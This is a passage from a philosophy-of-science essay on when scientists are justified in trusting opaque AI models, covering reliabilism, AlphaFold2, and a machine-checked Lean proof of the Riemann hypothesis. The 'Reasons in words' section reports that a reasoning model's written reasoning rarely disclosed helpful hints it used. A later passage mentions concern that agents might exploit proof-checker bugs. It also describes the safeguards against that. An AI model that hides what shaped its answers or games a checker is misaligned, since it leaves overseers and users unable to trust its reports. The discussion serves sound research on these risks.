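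Humphreys suggested that we count a model as reliable only if none of its answers is wrong by more than an agreed limit. Rathkopf and Heinrichs point out that no finite number of tests could establish that a model meets this rule. The rule might also make us reject an accurate model with occasional strange errors in favour of a less accurate one whose errors look familiar.

### Reasons in words

The networks Duede had in mind mostly produced classifications and predictions. Language models can now write out paragraphs of reasoning before they answer, which makes them look much more like experts. If the written argument is complete and anyone can check it, it doesn't matter whether it reflects how the model reached its answer, just as it didn't matter with Poincaré. It does matter when readers have to trust the model for part of the answer, because the stated reasons may not be the ones that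 led to it.

Researchers test this by adding a hint to a question and checking whether the written reasoning mentions it. In *Lie to Me* (2026), Cornish and Rogers gave 445 logic puzzles to DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025. The model's reasoning acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. So someone reading the reasoning behind a correct answer would seldom have learned that the model had been given help.

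Some researchers think such tests are too harsh. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) examines a common version, which adds a sentence saying that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer, and focuses on cases where the model switches to that answer. It argues that the written reasoning can be faithful even if it never mentions the professor, since an account can leave something out without misdescribing the rest. That seems fair about faithfulness, but the omission can still matter to a scientist. If a colleague gave a sound-looking argument for a diagnosis but forgot to mention having seen the answer beforehand, we would be missing something we needed to know.

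These experiments used models that are small or old by the standards of late 2026, so the percentages may not apply to current ones. But the experiments show that fluent reasons are not enough to meet Duede's demand. Someone still has to check the argument or find out what produced the answer.

### A proof that nobody has read

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture with far-reaching consequences for the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge had found it with the company's AI model, Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical argument. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct.

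They had to establish four things. First, Lean's version of the hypothesis had to match what mathematicians mean by it, which number theorists had already checked. Second, the code had to compile, which dozens of people confirmed. Third, the code had to prove that exact statement and not a similar one, so two independent tools compared what it proved with that statement. Finally, the proof had to be valid, and several checking programs written in different languages accepted it. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, also reports that the main theorems depend on no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones.

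Here anyone can examine the first-order reasons. Claude's reliability has no bearing on whether the theorem is true, because the proof would be just as good if Claude had produced a thousand wrong ones first. This fits Duede's exception for outputs that people can check independently. The proof checker is an instrument rather than an expert, and in Duede's terms it is theoretically mediated, because it applies explicit logical rules that people chose and understand.

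A checker can have bugs. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner 2026) recounts that powerful AI models helped people find several in 2026, both in Lean's kernel, the small program that ultimately accepts or rejects proofs, and in other checkers. Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of writing a real proof, though Breitner has not seen one do so without being asked. One safeguard is to run several independent checkers, which are unlikely to share a bug. Another is to prove mathematically that the checker works, and Breitner had just written such a checker when the Riemann proof appeared.

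Hardwig's chain does not end with a person here, because no one has gone through the whole argument. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge first said a written version would exceed 250,000 pages, then said this was a joke and the real figure was 60,000. People can inspect any step, and they understand the rules that the checkers apply to every step. That seems enough to justify believing the theorem, even if Hardwig would have expected the chain to end with a person.

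In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede define a proof as something that people can share and understand and that gives them insight, and they say that the AI proofs have not met this definition. Mathematicians do want to know why the hypothesis is true, and the checkers can't show why. But this lack of understanding gives us no reason to doubt the theorem, and Duede's 2022 paper was about what entitles us to believe.

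### Trusting people who do not understand the model

Most scientific predictions cannot be checked the way Lean checks a proof. A parallel debate, which began with Koskinen's paper, concerns whom scientists can trust when they use an opaque model whose output they cannot check in this way. The paper cites Duede's work on AI in scientific discovery but not his paper on instruments and experts.

Koskinen starts from the widely held view that science depends on trust between people. Researchers rely on colleagues' work that they have neither the time nor the expertise to check, so they must trust those colleagues not to be careless or dishonest. This view also covers instruments, because somebody understands them and can answer for them. When we cross a bridge, we trust the engineers. But nobody, including its developers, fully understands an opaque AI system, so Koskinen concludes that nobody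 can take informed responsibility for it and that scientists rely on it blindly.

Peters replies that people can take responsibility for a system without fully understanding how it works, as long as they can design, monitor and control it so that it follows accepted procedures and works reliably. Parents are often liable for damage done by a three-year-old, though they cannot explain everything that goes on in the child's brain. If full understanding were necessary, researchers could not take responsibility for their own conclusions, because they do not fully understand their own minds.

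The example of the child doesn't help much. Koskinen answered that moral and legal responsibility generally don't require the informed responsibility that scientists need, and indeed a parent who pays for a broken window may not know whether the child's account of it is true. The point about researchers' own minds is better, but Koskinen can again say that scientists give one another public reasons. In reply, Peters sets out what developers would have to do to earn scientists' trust. Among other things, their models must be accurate and validated by experts, and must come with sufficiently faithful explanations. Peters admits that current explanation methods may be far from meeting this standard, and suggests that trust can come in degrees.

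In *Of Opaque Oracles*, Ortmann (2025) argues that we don't need to trust an opaque system if researchers have compellingly established by experiment that it is reliable for the use in question. We still need to trust the people who ran the tests. Ortmann's example is AlphaFold2, a Google DeepMind system that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence.

AlphaFold2 was tested in 2020 in CASP, a contest held every two years since 1994. The organizers hand out the sequences of proteins whose structures laboratories have worked out but not yet published, so entrants cannot look up the answers. The assessors don't know whose predictions they are judging. The main score is the average of the percentages of amino acids placed within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). A prediction with 80%, 92%, 98% and 100%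 of its amino acids within those distances would score 92.5. AlphaFold2's median score was 92.4, and John Moult, who co-founded the contest, has said that a score of about 90 is informally considered competitive with experimental methods.

This case shows a gap in Duede's argument. He asks what justifies the belief that a *model* is reliable, but when he discusses experts he looks for first-order reasons for each *output*. Comparisons between AlphaFold2's predictions and the measured structures are first-order reasons to believe that it is reliable, even though nobody can explain why it places a particular amino acid where it does. A biologist who has never seen these comparisons can rely on the assessors, who have, so the chain of authority ends with people who have the relevant evidence.

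That evidence is still a track record, and it covers only the kinds of structure the assessors tested. CASP has since been extending its tests, and *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych 2025) describes a round that included RNA, molecules that take more than one shape, and proteins bound to small molecules. Most of the entries, especially the more successful ones, used some version of AlphaFold. According to *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* (Zakharova 2024), scientists mostly take AlphaFold's predictions at face value and build further models on them, and experiments come much later. If a prediction is wrong for a kind of protein that CASP never covered, they may not find out until a drug designed around it fails.

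## Computational reliabilism and the missing account of the new category

Duede thinks that if deep learning fits none of the familiar categories, something else must justify scientists' confidence in it. Given what the models have achieved, he calls it overly pessimistic to conclude that scientists have no justification for relying on them. But he spends only a couple of paragraphs on what the justification might be.

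### Experimenting on the model

Duede suggests that scientists can observe and experiment on the models themselves. A biologist who experiments on cells can also experiment on the network that makes predictions about cells. Duede counts interpretability techniques as early examples and calls them "nascent but promising", although he has just argued that they often fail to provide the justification we need. He also mentions work by the philosopher Tim Räz that connects explanations of deep learning with statistical explanation, which identifies the factors that change an outcome's probability.

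Grote and colleagues object that Duede doesn't explain what an expanded concept of reliability would look like, beyond developing the right interpretability tools. They also point out that the tools need checking. Leading explanation methods can disagree with one another, and people can deliberately fool them. A scientist who uses such a tool to check a deep learning model still needs a reason to think the tool is reliable.

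The new category faces a further difficulty, which they do not raise. If experiments revealed the general rules a network follows, the network would count as a theoretically mediated instrument, as Duede accepts, and its justification would be an old one. If experiments only showed how often the network is right under various conditions, they would amount to a more thorough track record. A new category would have to lie somewhere in between. For example, dermatologists might cover the ruler in a photograph, change the lighting and alter the edge of the mole, and find that only altering the edge affects a network's diagnosis. They still wouldn't know its rule, but they would have some reason to expect it to work in a clinic that doesn't use rulers. This is probably the best way to develop Duede's suggestion. However, the engineers at Dow Chemical did something similar when they found out what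 was interfering with their spectrometer, so the justification is not obviously new.

### Reliability from the outside

Philosophers already had a theory about when to believe the output of a program that nobody can follow. In *Grounds for Trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) adapted Goldman's process reliabilism to computer simulations and called the result computational reliabilism. They count a belief about a simulation's results as justified if it comes from a reliable simulation, whether or not anyone has surveyed the steps of the computation.

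Unlike Goldman, Durán and Formanek require researchers who consider a method reliable to give reasons for thinking so. Suppose a simulation of how neighbourhoods become segregated starts by scattering households at random. If the random number generator is faulty, researchers should not trust the results, so they need grounds for trusting the generator too. Durán and Formanek admit they cannot say where this chain of justification ends.

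They list four sources of reliability:

1. Verification and validation. Verification checks that the program solves its equations correctly, and validation checks that its results match the world closely enough for their intended use.
2. Robustness analysis. Researchers build several models with different structures and see whether they agree. If they do, the result is less likely to come from a quirk of one model.
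3. A history of successful and unsuccessful implementations. Engineers keep methods that have worked and drop those that have failed.
4. Expert knowledge. Durán and Formanek consider this rather weak by itself, because experts can be idiosyncratic.

Durán (2026), in *Beyond Transparency*, extends the theory to machine learning. In his version, a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if a reliable algorithmic system produced it. Such a system's outputs are true, or scientifically valid, most of the time, because people have designed, coded and maintained it according to a range of "reliability indicators". The system includes the code and the people and practices around it.

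The words "only if" make this stronger than the 2018 definition, and perhaps too strong. If a proof checker confirmed a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, we could be justified in believing the hypothesis even if the program that wrote the proof were unreliable. Durán could answer that the checker is part of the system, but then the checker provides all the justification.

Durán sorts the indicators into three types. The first is technical performance, which includes accuracy, the handling of data and tests on unfamiliar cases. It also includes lessons from past failures, such as that of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose poorly tested software gave patients overdoses.

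The second type is scientific practice, meaning the expertise and established knowledge that go into a system. During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers used a drug-discovery system called BenevolentAI to look for existing drugs that might help. It suggested baricitinib, an arthritis drug, using a graph of known relationships between diseases, genes and drugs. The graph showed that baricitinib inhibits a protein involved in the virus's entry into cells. Durán imagines another program that suggests a drug from data analysis alone, without this biology. Researchers would not be justified in believing its suggestion until they had connected it with what they knew about the disease and run clinical trials.

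Durán's third type is social assessment, in which other scientists debate the outputs and decide what to accept. After the baricitinib suggestion, some scientists warned that the drug could weaken patients' defences against other viruses, which is especially dangerous for people with poor immunity. Such debates can also correct a misunderstanding of what an accurate model predicts. Durán cites a network that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk. The rating was statistically accurate, but physicians often assume that such predictions are based on everyone receiving the same care, when care actually differs with a patient's background. If asthmatic patients had done well because they received extra care, a doctor who sent them home because of the score would deprive them of the care that had kept their risk low.

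Durán says the importance of each indicator depends on context, and he leaves open what to do when they conflict. So scientists can learn from his theory what kinds of evidence to collect, but not when they have enough.

### A face classifier for "criminality"

Durán's main example of an unreliable system is a network with an excellent score. In 2016 the computer scientists Wu and Zhang trained it to classify people as criminal or non-criminal from their faces. They used about 1,850 identity photographs, about 1,120 of people without convictions and the rest of people who had been convicted or were wanted by the police.

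They reported a score of 0.954, which is the area under a curve that plots true positives against false positives. If we picked one photograph at random from each group, the network would rate the criminal's photograph as the more criminal about 95% of the time. Durán takes the score to mean that the network was right about 95% of the time, but the share of correct answers is a different figure, which depends on the rating at which the network starts calling people criminals.

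Wu and Zhang then retrained the network on randomly assigned labels, and its accuracy fell to about 48%, roughly chance. They did this to rule out overfitting, where a network memorizes its training examples without learning anything that applies to new ones. The result suggests that the two original sets of photographs differed, but we can't tell from it whether they differed in the shape of people's faces or in something incidental, such as how people had posed.

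Even a real difference might be of little use outside the dataset. Suppose the network were right about 95% of criminals and 95% of everyone else, and the police used it on 10,000 people of whom 100 were criminals. It would flag 95 criminals and 495 other people, so only about 16% of those flagged would be criminals.

Durán himself objects that the network has only the first type of indicator. Whether someone is a criminal depends on laws and social conditions, and Wu and Zhang did not connect their categories with any established research on crime. Accuracy alone doesn't make up for this. Durán points out that Ptolemy's astronomy also predicted well, although it was wrong about how the planets move.

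Duede is surely right to reject the classifier that predicts criminality from faces, but the lack of a theory can't be the whole reason, since alchemists could rely on litmus without one. The difference is that we have positive reasons to doubt that faces reveal criminality. Courts and police decide who is labelled a criminal, and their decisions vary from place to place, so we should not expect a pattern in one set of photographs to hold elsewhere. Background knowledge like this helps us judge whether past accuracy is likely to continue.

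Durán also uses this case to argue against transparency. He argues that Wu and Zhang reasoned in a circle, because they justified the network's outputs by the same internal functions that produced them. But measuring a network's accuracy doesn't require looking inside it, and Durán lists accuracy among the external indicators. Looking inside might even have helped, because anyone who learned that the network classified people by the curve of their mouths would have had a good reason to ignore its outputs.

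### Is the justification new?

Duede does not cite Durán and Formanek, whose paper had appeared four years earlier. Durán's *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (2025) places Duede among the philosophers who treat reliability as a matter of how people design and build algorithms. This is an odd reading, since Duede's main question is what justifies a belief. A footnote in the 2026 chapter also lists a 2022 work by Duede, probably the same paper, as a critique of reliabilism. Neither philosopher compares the two views in detail, so how they fit together is a matter of interpretation.

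Duede and Durán both think that scientists can be justified in relying on deep learning, but that a good score is not enough to justify it. Durán describes reliability as a tendency to give true outputs over an appropriate range of cases, including cases that have not come up yet, so a record of past successes is only evidence of reliability.

Durán's view seems to count against Duede's claim of novelty. Durán says a microscope is reliable because of the optical laws behind its design and calibration, the skill of its users, and a scientific community that can judge what those users report. He thinks the indicators support the reliability of algorithms in the same way. If so, we justify our reliance on microscopes and networks in the same general way. Computational reliabilism also can't be Duede's missing category, because Durán and Formanek developed it for simulations, which Duede considers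 familiar.

Duede could reply that a network has no counterpart to the optical laws. That difference is real, but it may only mean that we have less evidence of a familiar kind. We can describe justification so broadly that nearly everything scientists use falls into one category, or so narrowly that networks need their own. Computational reliabilism therefore doesn't refute Duede, but it requires him to explain why the missing laws make the justification different in kind and not just weaker.

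The deeper disagreement is about whether scientists must be able to assess the process that produces an output. Imagine two skin cancer networks with identical test results, built by equally competent teams and approved by the same experts. One responds to moles and the other to rulers, but nobody knows this. On Durán's definition, a doctor who believes the first network's diagnosis may be justified while a doctor who believes the second's is not, although both have the same evidence. Duede asks what entitles scientists to believe that a model is reliable, and the evidence supports that belief equally for both doctors.

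Computational reliabilism can answer Duede's question too, because it requires researchers to give reasons for thinking a method is reliable. The remaining dispute is whether those reasons can all come from outside the process. It seems they can for cases like those already tested, but for unfamiliar cases we need some idea of what the method's successes depended on. Durán would look for this in the scientific knowledge built into a system, but many deep learning models contain little of it. He says researchers who use such models have to rely on background knowledge or on later assessment of the outputs. That brings him close to Duede, whose problem arises when scientists accept an output they cannot independently check.

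### Rare but serious errors

Humphreys, who gave the earlier example of the man who mistakes a cube for a hippopotamus, made a related objection to reliabilism in a 2020 talk. A program might be right nearly all the time and then make one terrible mistake, such as identifying an innocent person as the suspect in a crime. The mistake barely changes the success rate, so a reliabilist would still call the program reliable. Humphreys thinks the mistake could be serious enough to make us stop calling it reliable.

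Durán gives the example of the Ariane 5 rocket, which was lost about 37 seconds after launch in 1996. Its guidance software, reused from Ariane 4, tried to store a number in a 16-bit format that cannot hold values above 32,767. The number was too large because the new rocket flew differently. The software had a good record on Ariane 4, but those flights had not tested it under these conditions.

Durán replies that a serious error should lead us to ask what went wrong before we give up on the system, and he distinguishes four situations:

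- The error may be a random fault. If it recurs when we run the program again under similar conditions, it is probably systematic.
- Conditions may have changed, as when people began wearing masks in front of face recognition cameras. We should then suspend our judgement that the system is reliable until the old conditions return or developers adapt it.
- We may have relied on the wrong indicator, as Wu and Zhang did. If a better one is available and undermines our belief, we have to accept it.
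- An indicator may be missing. NarxCare, a system that scores patients' risk of misusing prescription drugs, wrongly flagged a woman because her pets' prescriptions were in her name. Here Durán relies on experts to examine and, if necessary, overrule the output.

The first test doesn't help much with image classifiers. A trained classifier normally gives the same answer to the same image, so its mistakes will recur and count as systematic. The other three are sensible, but they are mostly useful once we have noticed an error or a change in conditions. The woman's doctors could have discovered the mistake by checking her history, but they would have needed a reason to check.

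Durán concedes that his conditions probably don't cover every case. He adds that serious errors are a problem for any account of when to believe algorithms, and that Humphreys may be expecting more certainty than any account can provide. This seems right, since we don't stop believing an experienced radiologist after one bad mistake, although we may want a second opinion on similar scans.

### Norms, users and certifiers

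Grote and colleagues raise a different worry about the original four sources. Relying on expert knowledge and a history of successful use makes sense in a field that already has sound standards for using a tool. But machine learning often disrupts those standards. Legal scholars, for example, disagree about how much weight judges should give to algorithmic risk scores. Computational reliabilism is supposed to give us a better grasp of when we should believe these models, but it may therefore presuppose that grasp.

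This charge is stronger in some fields than in others. Structural biologists could judge AlphaFold2 by their blind prediction contest, a standard that did not depend on anyone's opinion of deep learning. Courts have nothing comparable for risk scores. Durán does not answer the charge directly, but he describes all justification by indicators as provisional and open to correction. That reasonably describes how standards develop, though it doesn't help a judge who has to decide a case before those standards exist.

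In *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, Schmidt and Blatt (2026) accept much of computational reliabilism but propose three changes. Their main example is KIARA, a project developing a robot that explores dangerous places and maps their radiation.

Their first change is to assess the person and the program together. If the robot's screen shows "door, 100%", a newcomer may conclude that there is certainly a door, while someone who knows the system's limits will be more careful. Both see the same output, but only one of them may be forming beliefs reliably. Similarly, police officers using the radiation map need to know that its designers intended it for radiation from solid objects, because a contaminated laboratory may contain other sources.

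The second change is to require more reliability when mistakes would do more harm. A map that is right about 99 rooms in 100 might be good enough for planning which rooms to survey first, but not for sending people in without protection. Schmidt and Blatt connect this with a disputed philosophical view called pragmatic encroachment, on which the practical stakes affect whether a belief is justified or counts as knowledge. We can accept their advice without accepting that view. The officer's evidence might justify the same belief in both situations, but sending people in without protection might require stronger evidence than planning a survey does.

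Their third change gives a central role to certifiers, independent institutions that assess systems for people who can't do so themselves. Certifiers would need a "construction model" from the developers, listing the main components, how they interact, and what problems the developers expect. Schmidt and Blatt argue that knowing what kinds of errors to expect requires some information about a system's inner workings, so computational reliabilism can't avoid transparency altogether. They do not cite Duede, but this is a limited concession to his side of the argument, because a list of components would not reveal what a trained network has learned to respond to.

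### How others have used Duede's paper

Philosophers have cited Duede's paper for different purposes. In a survey of the field, Grote and colleagues discuss it as an argument that opacity blocks the usual ways of assessing reliability. Durán cites it as an example of an approach he does not take. Žliobaitė cites it in developing the idea of AI systems as measuring instruments that learn. The University of Lisbon's Faculty of Letters also hosts a copy, which suggests someone there has used it in teaching.

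None of these philosophers gives a full account of the new category that Duede proposed. Žliobaitė's concept of learned instruments comes closest, but it extends the category of instruments instead of replacing it.
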